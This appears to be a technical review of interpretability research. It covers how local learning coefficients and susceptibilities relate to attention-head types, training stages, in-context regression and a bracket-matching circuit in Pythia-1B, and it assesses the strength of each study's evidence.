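A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next token at every position. Attention heads allow it to use earlier tokens in these predictions. At each position, a head computes a query vector and compares it with the key vectors at that position and all earlier ones. It then copies information from those positions to the current one, taking the most from positions whose keys best match the query. Heads in the same layer work in parallel, and heads in later layers can use what earlier heads have copied.

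A previous-token head attends almost entirely to the previous position. An induction head in a later layer can use its output to complete a repeated phrase. For example, if a text mentions "Ada Lovelace" and, some sentences later, "Ada" again, the induction head can help predict "Lovelace" as the next word.

1. At "Lovelace", the previous-token head stores the fact that the token before was "Ada".
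2. At the second "Ada", the induction head searches for earlier positions that came just after an "Ada", and finds "Lovelace".
3. The induction head copies "Lovelace" forward, which makes it a likely next token.

The same steps work for any pair of tokens, so the circuit doesn't need to memorise names.

*Phase Transitions in Attention* (Lavie, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) derives how the previous-token half of this circuit emerges in a Bayesian learner. The network has a single head and must output the previous token at each position in a random sequence. The paper reduces the posterior over attention patterns to two numbers, one for attending to all positions equally and one for attending to the previous position. With the usual softmax attention, the most probable pattern switches abruptly to copying at about 300 training sequences, and the transition also appears in ordinary training.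 With a simplified linear form of attention, copying develops gradually. The softmax result gives a theoretical reason to expect a sudden transition when a network has only this task to learn, but a language model always has others to learn as well.

### Measuring one head at a time

The LLC of a whole network is a single number, so it can't show which head has changed. In *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) therefore divide the weights into one head's weights, v, and all the others, u, and hold u at its trained value. They can also replace the training data with another distribution q′. The refined LLC is the exponent λ in the volume law when the volume includes only settings of v near the trained value v*, and ε limits the change in the loss on q′. The LLC is weight-refined if only some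 weights vary and data-refined if q′ differs from the training data, and it can be both. To estimate it, Wang and colleagues run the usual sampler but update only the head's weights and draw every batch from q′.

The refined LLCs of the parts don't add up to the LLC of the whole network. In the eight-weight linear network with both matrices at zero, each matrix has a refined LLC of 0, while the network's LLC is 1.5. Measuring one head with the others fixed also misses any flat direction in which a change in one head offsets a change in another. The definition also assumes that v* is a local minimum of the loss on q′. This can fail on new data, since a network trained on general text need not be at a minimum for code.

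Every head has the flat direction that comes from rescaling W_O against W_V, so this direction can't explain differences between the heads' true LLCs.

### Grouping heads by their curves

Wang and colleagues studied a transformer with two layers of eight attention heads each and about 3 million weights. It has no MLP layers, the blocks of ordinary neurons that most transformers place between attention layers. It trained for about 50,000 steps on part of the Pile, a large collection of text from many sources. Hoogland and colleagues had already measured the LLC of the same network as a whole. Head 1:6 means head 6 in layer 1, counting both from zero.

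Wang and colleagues identified the types of head without using the LLC. Attention patterns had already shown that 0:1 and 0:4 are previous-token heads and that 1:6 and 1:7 are induction heads. Head 0:5 attends almost entirely to the current token. For every head, they replaced the output with its average and collected the 1,000 tokens whose predictions worsened most. They used a program to check whether each token continued a repeated phrase, closed a bracket or a construction such as "neither … nor", or completed a common phrase, possibly with gaps in it (a "multigram"), and they also read examples. The remaining 11 heads mostly predict multigrams, and three of them specialise in brackets and similar constructions.

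Heads of the same type had refined LLC curves of similar height and shape, with peaks and dips at similar times. Wang and colleagues write that it wasn't obvious beforehand how the LLC would relate to the types, so they discovered this agreement rather than predicted it.

They then used four clustering algorithms to group similar curves. With two groups in layer 1, three of the four algorithms separated the induction heads from the multigram heads. With three groups in layer 0, two algorithms exactly recovered the previous-token heads, the current-token head and the multigram heads. The other two put the current-token head with the previous-token heads and split the multigram heads. Wang and colleagues chose the number of groups by looking at the curves. In layer 0, two groups would have scored best on a standard measure of how well groups are separated, but they argue that such measures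 are unreliable with only eight curves.

Three more networks, trained from different random seeds, provide a better test. Wang and colleagues assigned the heads of these networks to the groups they had fitted on the first one. In layer 1, the two-group clustering isolated exactly the induction heads in all three networks. There are 127 ways to split eight heads into two groups, so this is unlikely to be luck. In layer 0, the three-group clustering matched the types in one network, misplaced one head in another and failed to separate the current-token head in the third. These results may slightly overstate the match, because Wang and colleagues used the clustering algorithm that transferred best to the new networks.

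The heads' final LLCs suggest that the LLC tracks how much information a head stores. Multigram heads with a higher final LLC predicted more distinct phrases, with an r² of 0.78 in layer 0 and 0.81 in layer 1. In layer 1, the heads that follow a simple rule, such as the induction heads and the bracket-matching head 1:5, had lower LLCs. This agrees with the modular addition results, where the LLC tracked the amount of stored information rather than the number of steps in the calculation. But the correlations involve only a handful of heads per layer, and the phrase counts depend partly on lists that Wang and colleagues compiled by hand.

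### Measuring the heads on code

Computer code often repeats variable names and syntax but contains few of the stock phrases of ordinary prose. Wang and colleagues therefore predicted that induction heads would have higher LLCs on code than on general text, and that heads specialising in prose phrases would have lower ones. Their measurements matched both predictions, but they don't say whether they made the predictions before measuring. We would expect the same results under the deflationary reading, since the network presumably relies more on induction heads when it processes code.

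Heads 1:6 and 1:7 ended training with almost the same LLC on general text, but 1:6 had a clearly higher LLC on code. Wang and colleagues inferred that 1:6 had specialised in repeated patterns typical of code. They then ablated each head and checked which token predictions worsened most. For 1:6, these more often involved punctuation and special characters. The check relied mainly on reading examples, but the geometry of the loss landscape had given them evidence about the head before they ablated it.

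On code, the LLC of head 1:6 also peaked several thousand steps later than that of head 1:7. To test whether the heads formed at different times, Wang and colleagues ablated one and measured how much better the network predicted the 500th token of a text than the 50th. This advantage from context appeared at different times for the two heads, in the order expected from the LLC curves, which supports the timing claim for individual heads.

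They repeated the comparison between code and general text in Pythia-70M, a pretrained language model with about 70 million weights. The comparison picked out the model's only previous-token head and most of its induction heads, with one exception.

### A circuit that nobody had described

Wang and colleagues also found a second circuit using refined LLCs. This time, they used the predictions of a one-layer transformer as the data distribution. Such a network can learn only simple multigrams, so the LLC on its predictions indicates how much of a head's information is about these multigrams. They expected this information to decline once heads in different layers began working together on more complex phrases.

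It declined most in a group of heads that included the layer 0 multigram heads. This was unexpected, because ablation had shown these heads to be involved mainly in multigrams throughout training. The paper tentatively suggests that the heads were shifting from simple phrases to supplying information to the multigram heads in layer 1.

Other measurements supported the guess. At step 8,500, head 0:7 helped predict words such as "Fitzgerald" and "transformation", but by the end of training both it and head 1:5 mattered most for closing brackets. Composition scores, which use the weights to measure how much one head reads from another's output, rose together for the multigram heads of the two layers. Wang and colleagues also used path patching, which changes only the information flowing between particular components, to ablate the layer-0 multigram heads in the input to head 1:5. This made the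 network worse at closing nested brackets, starting at about the time they had predicted from the curves. For brackets without nesting, the effect was small by the end of training.

This comes close to the evidence required for the strong reading, which is a connection found through geometry and confirmed by patching. However, the curves only indicated certain heads and a certain period, and the researchers supplied the connection themselves. Composition scores also take much less compute to calculate than LLCs and might have been enough to find the circuit.

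### Susceptibilities

A refined LLC still gives one number per head and dataset. *Structural Inference* (Baker, Wang and colleagues, 2025) extracted much more detail from the same network by measuring how each head responds to individual tokens.

Let φ be the rise in the ordinary loss when only one head's weights vary. Now replace a small fraction h of the training data with data from another source, such as legal opinions. This adds h·ΔL to the loss, where ΔL is the loss on the new source minus the loss on the ordinary data. The posterior weight of each nearby parameter is then multiplied by exp(−nβ·h·ΔL), and the average of φ shifts. Its rate of change at h = 0, divided by nβ, is the susceptibility:

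χ = −Cov(φ, ΔL).

The covariance is taken over parameters near the trained one, so the network doesn't need to be retrained on the new data. Baker and colleagues show that a quantity closely related to χ is, up to constant factors, the rate at which the head's refined LLC changes as the data shift. If the new source consists of one token in one context, χ measures the head's response to that token. They interpret a value below the head's average as a sign that the head helps predict the token, and a value above it as a sign that the head suppresses the token.

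The response matrix has a row for each token in its context and a column for each head. Baker and colleagues took 20,000 tokens from each of a range of datasets, including code, patents and scientific papers. They then analyzed each layer separately using principal component analysis, which describes a matrix as a sum of patterns, starting with the one that accounts for the most variance.

| Component | Variance, layer 0 | Variance, layer 1 | Heads | Main contrast between tokens |
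|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95.34% | 99.14% | All respond alike | Word starts and spaces against word endings, repeated phrases and closing brackets |
| 2 | 1.83% | 0.39% | Induction circuit against the rest | Repeated phrases against word endings |
| 3 | 0.73% | 0.11% | Includes the three bracket heads | Closing brackets against a mixture that differs by layer |

The second component is small, but in layer 1 it accounts for almost half of the variance left by the first. Because the first component is roughly uniform across heads, the second must be positive for some heads and negative for others. Many such splits are possible, and Baker and colleagues report that in all four networks the second component separates the induction circuit from the other heads.

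The algorithm had no information about head types, which makes this result better evidence for recovery than the clustering of curves. But the researchers already knew the circuit when they recognised it in the output. They also count the current-token head 0:5 as part of the circuit, although Wang and colleagues had classified that head separately and said they didn't fully understand its role. The third component matches the bracket heads less clearly, since it also includes heads with other functions. None of the components shows how the heads are connected, for example that the induction heads read from the previous-token heads.

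As a check, Baker and colleagues repeated the analysis with susceptibilities to whole datasets, measured throughout training. The multigram heads of layer 1 again separated from the induction heads. But the second component mainly contrasted those multigram heads with the previous-token head 0:1, and the induction heads stood out only in the third component, so the rest of the circuit did not reappear as a group.

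For two heads on two datasets, Baker and colleagues found almost no correlation between a head's susceptibility to a token and the change in that token's loss when they ablated the head. They conclude that susceptibilities contain information that ablation misses. But the lack of correlation is puzzling, because if a negative susceptibility means that a head helps to predict a token, removing the head should usually make that token less likely. The first component may be hiding a correlation, since it dominates the variance and is nearly the same for all heads. Repeating the comparison without that component would show whether the part of the susceptibility specific to each head correlates with the effect of ablation.

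### Would simpler measures separate the heads?

Wang and colleagues compared their curves with three kinds of ablation, a simpler method that did rather well. Ablation scores distinguished the previous-token heads, the current-token head and induction head 1:7, though head 1:6 stood out less. When they replaced each head's output with its output on a different text, the final ranking of the heads was very close to the ranking by refined LLC. They made these comparisons by eye and did not report clustering the ablation curves, so we don't know whether the same algorithms would have grouped the heads just as well from those curves.

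The sum of the Hessian's eigenvalues distinguished the types of head somewhat less well. It partly separated them in layer 0, but in layer 1 the curve for induction head 1:6 could be mistaken for that of a multigram head, and the results on code were too noisy to interpret.

The ablation scores also show how coarse the LLC estimates are. Wang and colleagues set nβ to 30, so an estimate of 30, which is typical for these heads, means the sampled weights raise the average loss by 1. In their plots, ablating a layer-1 head never raises the loss by more than about 0.3. Taken at face value, these numbers mean the sampler disturbs a head so much that the network would have a lower loss without it. The estimates may still rank the heads usefully, as Wang and colleagues believe, but they probably reflect how badly a malfunctioning head disrupts the network more than flat directions close to the trained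 weights.

At that scale, the size of the weights could strongly affect the LLC estimates. Multiplying W_O by ten and dividing W_V by ten changes neither what a head computes nor its true LLC. But the sampler adds noise of the same size to every weight, so the noise in W_V now has ten times the effect on the output. Two heads that run the same algorithm could therefore get different estimates. Wang and colleagues don't compare the LLC curves with the norms of the heads' weights, which are very quick to compute.

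Susceptibilities take far more compute to measure. Baker and colleagues used 16 GPUs for 50 hours each to measure them token by token in the four networks. All four networks have the same architecture and training data. A fair comparison would apply the same clustering to ablation scores and weight norms from these networks, then test the resulting groups on networks with a different architecture.

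## Stages of training in small transformers

Measuring heads one at a time refined an earlier experiment on the same two-layer transformer. In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers*, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2025) estimated the LLC of the whole network throughout training and used the resulting curve to divide training into stages. They found that changes in the LLC coincide with recognisable events in a network's development. *Understanding AI from the Inside* calls this the central empirical result of developmental interpretability, and it is also the main evidence for the timing claim.

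They did the same with a much smaller transformer, of about 50,000 weights, trained on an artificial task called in-context linear regression. Each sequence consists of pairs (x, y), where y is t·x plus noise and t is a hidden vector drawn at random for that sequence. The network has to predict each y from the pairs before it. Since t is different in every sequence, the network can't memorise it and has to work it out from those pairs. This is a simple case of in-context learning, which means using information in the input to improve later predictions without changing any weights.

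### How the LLC curve sets the boundaries

Hoogland and colleagues estimate the LLC at many checkpoints, which are copies of the network saved at different points in training. They smooth the resulting curve, compute its slope against the logarithm of training time, and place a boundary at each plateau, where the slope is zero or close to it.

If training moves between solutions as the Bayesian posterior does, the LLC should level off before and after each move. A stage here is a period between two plateaus in which the LLC changes.

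The two networks have eight boundaries in total. At four, the LLC switches between rising and falling, so its slope must pass through zero. The other four are pauses in a longer rise or fall, where the slope may never reach zero, so whether they count depends on a tolerance the researchers choose. Checkpoint spacing and the amount of smoothing also matter. Once these choices are fixed, the procedure needs no further human judgement.

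The stages were fairly reproducible when Hoogland and colleagues trained each network with five random seeds. The language model's first four stages appeared in all five runs, though its last stage split further in three of them. All five stages of the regression model appeared in every run.

| Stage | Last step | Change in loss | Change in LLC | Behaviour | Internal change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
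| LM1 | 900 | −2.33 | +26.4 | Predicts from the current token alone | – |
| LM2 | 6,500 | −1.22 | +22.5 | Predicts common phrases of three or four tokens | Starts using token positions; future induction-circuit heads begin to connect |
| LM3 | 8,500 | −0.18 | −1.57 | In-context learning begins to improve | Previous-token heads form |
| LM4 | 17,000 | −0.40 | +8.62 | In-context learning improves | Induction heads form |
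| LM5 | 50,000 | −0.34 | +1.77 | None found | None found |
| LR1 | 1,000 | −0.32 | +21.4 | Ignores the examples and predicts about zero | – |
| LR2 | 40,000 | −2.21 | +149 | Learns from the examples | Embeddings lose dimensions; some heads stop responding to the input |
| LR3 | 126,000 | −0.07 | −12.3 | Gets worse on unusually large inputs | Many weights in the final normalisation layer go to zero |
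| LR4 | 320,000 | −0.05 | −44.1 | Gets worse still on large inputs | The collapse spreads to earlier normalisation layers |
| LR5 | 500,000 | −0.029 | +3.56 | None found | None found |

Some of the matches are quite precise. The language model's predictions are closest to simple two-token statistics at about the boundary between LM1 and LM2. Removing the weights that encode each token's position has almost no effect on the loss before that boundary, but raises it afterwards.

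The induction circuit fits the stages less neatly, because it develops across three of them. The heads that will form it begin to read from one another during LM2, before their attention patterns or the network's predictions visibly change. The previous-token heads then strengthen throughout LM3 and LM4, and the induction heads form in LM4.

Hoogland and colleagues found no significant change that matches two of the stages, LM5 and LR5. LM5 is a large gap because it covers two thirds of the language model's training, and the loss falls almost twice as much during it as during LM3. Per-head curves later suggested that a bracket circuit formed sometime after step 8,500, perhaps partly in LM5. Hoogland and colleagues say that their list of changes isn't exhaustive, and they expect only large-scale changes to produce plateaus in the LLC of a whole network. LR5 may not need an explanation, because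 its LLC rises by only 3.56, which is less than the average difference of about 4.2 between repeated estimates for the regression model.

### When the LLC falls

The stages in which the LLC rises are the least surprising, because a network that predicts well can get worse by more when a sampler disturbs its weights. These disturbances were large, as they were for single heads. The language model's estimate grew by about 58 during training, which, with nβ at about 22, corresponds to a rise in loss of about 2.7. At step 900, the end of LM1, the network's loss was about 2.1 above its final value. If the estimate started near zero, the parameters sampled around the finished network predict text worse, on average, than the network itself did at step 900.

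The loss keeps improving in all three stages where the LLC falls, so it is hard to explain the fall by a rise in loss. In LM3, the LLC falls by only about 3% of its previous rise. Hoogland and colleagues suggest that this may be related to interaction between heads, but leave the details to future work. In the regression model, the LLC falls by about a third of its earlier rise over LR3 and LR4 combined.

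Hoogland and colleagues conjecture that part of the fall comes from the last normalisation layer. A normalisation layer rescales the network's internal values and then multiplies each dimension by a learned weight. During LR3 and LR4, many of these weights go to zero in the last such layer, so the network's prediction depends on only a handful of dimensions. Later weights that act on the other dimensions can then change without affecting the prediction, like the weights feeding a column of zeros in the earlier example.

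They interpret a falling LLC as a simplification of the network's computation and compare it to grokking, though they say the mechanism isn't fully clear. If this is right, the regression model became simpler as it grew more accurate on typical sequences and less reliable on inputs much larger than usual. The simplification may have removed something that mattered only for those larger inputs.

These stages also fit poorly with the comparison to Bayesian learning. In LR4 both the loss and the LLC fall, which lowers both main terms of the free energy at any sample size. Judging by these terms alone, a Bayesian learner would never have favoured the earlier parameters. Hoogland and colleagues note that lowering the LLC at constant loss is one way to lower the free energy. This helps explain why the network leaves the earlier parameters but not why it stopped there first, and they call a full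 account of these stages an open problem.

### From "drives" to "and"

The team's wording has become more careful. Their 2024 companion post, *stagewise development in neural networks*, announced that in-context learning emerges in discrete, interpretable stages, and that probing the geometry can reveal these stages "in a model- and data-agnostic way". *Loss landscape geometry reveals stagewise development of transformers*, a workshop paper by the same six people (Wang, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues), described structure and geometry as changing "in tandem". The title of the 2024 preprint went further, claiming that degeneracy "drives" development.

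In the version published in 2025, Hoogland and colleagues replaced "drives" with "and" in the title, described the evidence as suggestive in the abstract, and called in the discussion for future research to look for a causal connection. The new title is more accurate because they observed degeneracy and structure changing during the same training runs but didn't alter one to see what happened to the other.

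Even the coincidence in time needs a better test. The stages cover all of training, so every change in the network falls within one of them, and a match is informative only if the change starts or stops near a boundary. A change can easily fall near a boundary by chance. If a metric changes at a random step between 100 and 50,000, chosen uniformly on a logarithmic scale, there is about a 24% chance that the change falls within 20% of one of the language model's four boundaries. With ten independent metrics, at least one would do so more than 90% of the time.

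Hoogland and colleagues found the stage boundaries first and then searched for changes that matched them. They measured two-token statistics, longer phrases, positional information, attention patterns and connections between heads, and could have reported whichever fitted best. However, they took several of these metrics from earlier work on induction heads rather than inventing them to match the boundaries.

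One control would be to choose the metrics, and a rule for dating their changes, on one training run and then apply both to new runs. Researchers could compare how many changes fall near the real boundaries with how many fall near randomly placed ones. They could also run the same boundary-finding procedure on curves that are easier to compute, such as the loss and the norm of the weights. Hoogland and colleagues made a similar comparison for the regression model and found only one of the four boundaries using two Hessian-based measures of curvature. But two of the four are clearly visible in the loss.

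The new runs have to differ in a way that shifts the transition. New random seeds hardly move the boundaries, so anything that always happens near step 8,500 would match every time, whether or not it was connected to the LLC. *The learning dynamics of geometric structure in transformers* shows how to shift the transition for a different structure, one that counts characters to predict line breaks. Ablating this structure has no effect early in training and does more harm as it forms, and starting from smaller weights delays the transition. If someone repeated this with the induction circuit and the LLC boundary moved with the circuit, a chance match would be much less plausible.

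A stricter experiment would prevent the circuit from forming, for example by blocking attention to the previous token during training. If the circuit causes the dip in LM3, the dip should disappear. That result would show only that forming a circuit changes the degeneracy. To show that degeneracy drives development, researchers would have to change the LLC of a solution first and then test whether training becomes more or less likely to reach that solution. *Patterning* tried to do this in its bracket experiment.

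### A general solution that gives way to a specialised one

If degeneracy influences training, it should help explain why a network learns one solution and later replaces it with another. Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, studied such a change in a version of the regression task. They drew M vectors once and reused them, instead of drawing a new vector t for every sequence. A network can solve this version in two ways.

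- It can use ridge regression, which fits the examples seen so far by least squares with a penalty on large coefficients. This works for any t, including ones the network has never met.
- It can memorise the M vectors and average them, giving more weight to those that fit the examples better. This specialised solution has the lowest possible loss on the training distribution, but it does worse on new vectors.

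Carroll and colleagues trained two-layer transformers with values of M from 1 to 32,768, and one with unlimited vectors. Networks with M up to 128 ended close to the specialised solution, and those with M of 362 or more ended close to ridge regression. For M between 16 and 128, the networks first approached ridge regression and then left it, so their loss on new vectors fell and then rose.

Carroll and colleagues confirmed this with a second analysis that used neither formula. They recorded every network's predictions on the same 512 sequences throughout training and applied principal component analysis to all the predictions together. The second component tracked the difference between the two solutions, although the first two components together accounted for only 27.5% of the variance.

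They explain the detour with the free energy formula, which trades off loss against LLC and gives the loss more weight as the amount of data grows. With few vectors to memorise, they expected the specialised solution to have both a lower loss and a lower LLC than ridge regression, so training would go straight to it. With an intermediate number, the specialised solution should have a lower loss but a higher LLC, so ridge regression should come first. With very many vectors, ridge regression is almost as accurate as the specialised solution, and the switch should come too late to be seen.

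A smaller loss gap delays the switch considerably. With an LLC gap of 20, for example, reducing the loss gap from 0.01 to 0.001 moves the switch from about n = 20,000 to about n = 250,000.

The LLC estimates partly confirm this explanation. Among networks that ended near the specialised solution, the LLC rose with M and passed that of ridge regression at about the values of M where the detour begins. This is better evidence than an LLC curve that rises as the loss falls, because the explanation holds only if the two solutions' LLCs are in a particular order, and the estimates could have shown a different order.

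However, the LLC stops rising above M = 32, although memorising 128 vectors should require a network to store more information than memorising 32. Carroll and colleagues suspect that these networks only approximate the specialised solution. They also measured the LLC of ridge regression in networks trained on very many vectors. The formula compares two solutions on the same data, so a more direct test would be to measure the LLC while a network passes through ridge regression on its way to specialising.

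Another difficulty is that, with enough data, a Bayesian learner would eventually switch to the specialised solution, but the networks with large M never left ridge regression. Carroll and colleagues don't know whether these networks lacked capacity or training time, had lost their ability to change, or don't behave like Bayesian learners. They also acknowledge that the trade-off in this form doesn't cover grokking, where the LLC falls.

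A simpler possibility is that gradient descent learns ridge regression faster. Other researchers have proposed a similar explanation for a related classification task, in which in-context learning appears quickly and memorisation replaces it later. The two accounts could be compared by using the estimated gaps in loss and LLC to predict how much longer a network should stay near ridge regression as M grows, but Carroll and colleagues made only qualitative predictions.

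### Mice, cheese and regret

*Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach to reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries actions and receives rewards instead of correct answers. The agent's policy gives the probability of each action in each situation. The return is the total reward, with later rewards counting for less. The agent's regret is the gap between the best achievable average return and its policy's average return.

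Their generalised posterior has the same form as the ordinary one, except that n is the number of recorded episodes and an estimate of the regret, G_n(w), replaces the loss. Some episodes may come from other policies, such as earlier versions of the agent, so each episode is weighted by the probability that the policy at w would take the same actions, divided by the probability under the policy that took them. The free energy is again n·G_n + λ·log n to leading order, where λ now measures how the volume of low-regret parameters shrinks.

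The theorem requires that no possible episode has a higher return than the best policy achieves on average from the same starting point. This holds in a deterministic environment if the network can represent an optimal policy, but it can fail when outcomes are partly random. For local minima that aren't optimal, the theorem also requires a condition on variance that researchers must verify in each case. This limits its use for stagewise learning, because an agent whose learning stalls partway through training is not yet at an optimum.

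The experiment used a simulated mouse looking for cheese in an 11 × 11 grid. In some episodes the cheese was in the top-left corner, and in the rest it could be anywhere. Elliott and colleagues predicted that regret would fall in sudden steps and that the LLC would rise at each step. In a typical run, the mouse first moved up or left at random, wherever the cheese was. It then headed for the corner, taking a route through the cheese when one existed, and finally learned to go straight to the cheese.

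Across 25 networks, the average LLC estimate was 28 (standard deviation 6) in the first phase, 126 (47) in the second and 329 (85) in the third. The researchers identified the phases automatically by measuring how far the network's policy was from each of these behaviours, which is a better design than drawing boundaries from the LLC curve and then looking for something that matches. We can't tell from these networks how often such phases occur, because the researchers chose the settings that most often produced two transitions.

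The result is still compatible with the deflationary reading. A mouse that always moves up or left can ignore the position of the cheese, so it presumably needs fewer weights than one that goes straight to the cheese. The effect of changing the rewards is also ambiguous. When the penalty for delay is smaller, random movement towards the corner has lower regret, so the formula predicts a later switch to the second phase. The switch came later, and in some settings the agents skipped that phase. But a smaller gap in regret also tends to make the gradient weaker, which could slow learning even if the LLC played no role.

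Elliott and colleagues link the second phase to goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent learns a goal that its designers didn't intend. An agent whose training stopped there would run to the corner even if the cheese was elsewhere. With limited data, the posterior could favour this simpler policy over the optimal one. They acknowledge that it is an open question whether gradient descent favours the simpler policy for the same reason.

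In every run, the LLC also fell gradually during the third phase, although the policy hardly changed. Elliott and colleagues attribute this to training finding simpler representations of the same policy. If they are right, the LLC can detect internal reorganisation that doesn't show in the agent's behaviour. But the fall could also come from unused weights collapsing, as in the regression model, with no change in how the agent chooses its route. Elliott and colleagues propose estimating refined LLCs for individual layers, which would show where in the network the change occurs. Deciding between the two explanations would also require examining the circuits in those layers.

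## A bracket-matching circuit in Pythia-1B

Researchers trained most of the networks described so far for their experiments. Pythia-1B is an ordinary pretrained language model with about a billion weights, and its developers released 154 checkpoints from its training. In *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, Ji, Wang and Sun (2026) compared the geometry of its loss landscape with a circuit they had first identified by interventions alone. They present this as the first such test in a pretrained language model. Wang and colleagues had already compared refined LLCs with head types in Pythia-70M, but not with all the parts of a circuit.

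### The task and the circuit

The model receives the prefix "Brackets:" followed by a string of nested brackets of up to four types, such as ( [ ] ). Wherever the next token is a closing bracket, the model should predict its type. A simple program can do this with a stack, a list that gains an item at each opening bracket and loses its latest item at each closing one. Researchers can therefore calculate what the program would store at every position, including the nesting depth and the distance back to the last unmatched opening bracket.

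Pythia-1B predicts the correct closing bracket at only 59.5% of the scored positions. Of its errors, 77% are opening brackets, which would usually also be legal. Its accuracy rises to 86% when its predictions are restricted to the four closing brackets.

Each of the model's 16 layers has eight attention heads and one MLP, for a total of 144 components. Ji and colleagues ablated each component by setting its output to zero. They then restored components one at a time to an ablated model until it recovered 80% of the original model's preference for the correct closing bracket over a wrong one. They used attention patterns and path patching to help assign 26 components to five stages.

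1. The MLP and all eight heads of layer 0 encode the current bracket.
2. Five MLPs and three heads in layers 1 to 5 update the stack.
3. Five heads in layers 7 to 14 look up which type of bracket has to close.
4. The MLP of layer 11 converts that type into a closing bracket.
5. The MLPs of layers 13 to 15 adjust the final prediction.

To check these roles, they identified the directions in which the components write information about the stack and removed those directions from the components' outputs. Accuracy on new strings fell from 61.4% to 14.8%, whereas removing the same number of random directions left it between 58.4% and 62.6%. This is strong evidence that the model uses a stack-like representation. Reading a quantity from the activations would have been much weaker evidence, because a linear probe could predict nesting depth fairly well (R² = 0.864) even before the model was trained.

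### One map from weights to predictions

Ji and colleagues change one component's weights by u and measure how far the model's predictions move from those of the unchanged checkpoint. Their measure, K(u), is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two sets of predictions, a version of the "behavioural loss" that Bushnaq and colleagues suggested. K is never negative and is zero at u = 0, so every checkpoint is an exact minimum of K, even in the middle of training.

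They derive the link between circuits and the LLC as follows.

1. Let G(u) list the changes in the model's log-odds (the logarithms of the ratios between output probabilities) for every input and scored position.
2. Near u = 0, K(u) lies between two positive multiples of ‖G(u)‖², because every output has a positive probability. Constant factors don't affect the exponent in the volume law, so K and ‖G‖² have the same LLC.
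3. The rank of the derivative of G is the number of independent ways in which small weight changes can alter the predictions. If this rank is the same number ρ everywhere near u = 0, a smooth change of coordinates turns G into (s₁, …, s_ρ, 0, …, 0).
4. K then rises like s₁² + … + s_ρ² and is flat in the remaining directions, so λ = ρ/2.

The Fisher matrix of K comes from the same derivative and has the same rank. Interventions also act on the same map. Patching the output of a component with changed weights into the original network gives exactly the same predictions as changing the weights themselves.

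The LLC and ablation can still disagree. Ji and colleagues give an example with one weight, θ = 1, where the model predicts a normal distribution with mean s·θ and variance one. The LLC is 1/2 for any positive s, but setting the weight to zero changes the predictions by s²/2, which is 0.005 if s = 0.1 and 50 if s = 10. The curvature of K is s², so it reflects the size of the effect. The derivation therefore gives a reason to expect curvature to track ablation but no reason to expect the LLC to do so.

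The theorem also requires the rank to be constant. The parameters that preserve the predictions then form a smooth surface, so the theorem applies only where the set of best parameters has no singular point. Where the rank changes, the LLC can differ from half the rank. For example, the loss (y + x²)² has an LLC of 1/2 when both weights vary. If y is fixed at zero, the loss becomes x⁴, which has an LLC of 1/4, while half the rank at x = 0 is zero. A refined LLC can therefore reflect a degeneracy that arises only because the other weights are fixed.

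### Total curvature and the number of constrained directions

The theorem concerns the limit of zero error, but any measurement uses a finite scale. Suppose the loss is quadratic with curvatures μᵢ, and we draw parameters at inverse temperature τ from a region of width r. The LLC estimate is then

½ · Σ τr²μᵢ / (1 + τr²μᵢ).

If τr² is small, the estimate is proportional to the sum of the curvatures, called the Fisher trace. If τr² is large, every direction with a curvature well above 1/(τr²) contributes about ½, so the estimate is roughly half the number of these constrained directions. For example, with two directions of curvature 1 and 0.01, the estimate is about 0.25 at τr² = 1, nearly all of it from the first direction. At τr² = 10,000 it is 0.995, and both directions contribute almost equally.

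Ji and colleagues measured the geometry of all 144 components at all 154 checkpoints. They scaled the changes so that one unit of u moves a weight by the typical size of the weights in its matrix at the end of training.

At the final checkpoint, the LLC estimates and ablation effects of the 144 components had a rank correlation of 0.64 (0.51 among the heads and 0.80 among the MLPs). The estimates used τr² = 10, a setting at which they ranked components almost exactly as the Fisher trace did, with a correlation of 0.997. Components with more curvature therefore tend to matter more under ablation, as the deflationary reading predicts.

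On brackets in natural text, the correlation fell to 0.16, and among the heads it was −0.18. Ji and colleagues note that they hadn't identified the circuit on such text, but the comparison doesn't depend on the circuit, because it uses the ablation effects of all 144 components on the same text. The small size of the natural sample may have contributed to the drop, as it had 177 closing brackets, compared with 5,493 in the synthetic one.

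The choice of coordinates also made a large difference. When Ji and colleagues added noise of the same absolute size to every weight instead of scaling it to each matrix, the correlations rose to 0.86 on synthetic strings and 0.56 on natural text. This also changed the overall amount of noise, so they can't attribute the improvement to the coordinates alone. Still, the true LLC doesn't depend on coordinates, so a correlation that changes this much with them is not a property of the LLC.

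### Did the geometry change when the circuit formed?

Testing the timing claim requires comparing changes in geometry with changes in ablation effect from one checkpoint to the next. The table gives median rank correlations across components, adjusted for the model's loss, the size of the weights and the training step. In the first, third and fourth columns, the values for every measure except the Fisher trace are also adjusted for that trace, where it applies.

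| Measure | Own ablation effect, all components | Median ablation effect in the model | Own effect, 26 circuit components | Own effect, 118 others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fisher trace | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.49 |
| Count of constrained directions (τr² = 10⁶) | 0.40 | 0.13 | 0.09 | 0.47 |
| Curvature when scaling the component's output | 0.97 | 0.12 | 0.80 | 0.98 |

A component's Fisher trace has a correlation of 0.51 with its own ablation effect, but it follows the median ablation effect in the whole model almost as well, so most of the agreement is a trend that the components share. Some of it seems specific to each component, because the correlation falls to 0.26 when Ji and colleagues pair a component's trace with the ablation effect of another component chosen at random.

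Even the direction of the trend depends on the units. Over training, the trace of the MLP in layer 2 falls from 2.80 to 0.51 if one measures changes relative to the final size of the weights, but rises from 0.13 to 0.51 if one measures them relative to the size of the weights at each checkpoint. A component's trace also depends on weights elsewhere in the network, which determine its input and how later layers use its output. Ji and colleagues swapped groups of weights between checkpoints and attributed only 21% of the changes in the trace to the component's own weights.

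The count of constrained directions is closer to what the LLC is supposed to measure, and it is more specific to each component. It tracks changes in ablation effect quite well outside the circuit (0.47) but hardly at all within it (0.09). Ji and colleagues explain that a circuit component grows in importance along directions that are already constrained, which increases the curvature in those directions without adding new ones. If so, a researcher watching the count would miss much of the growth of the components that perform the task.

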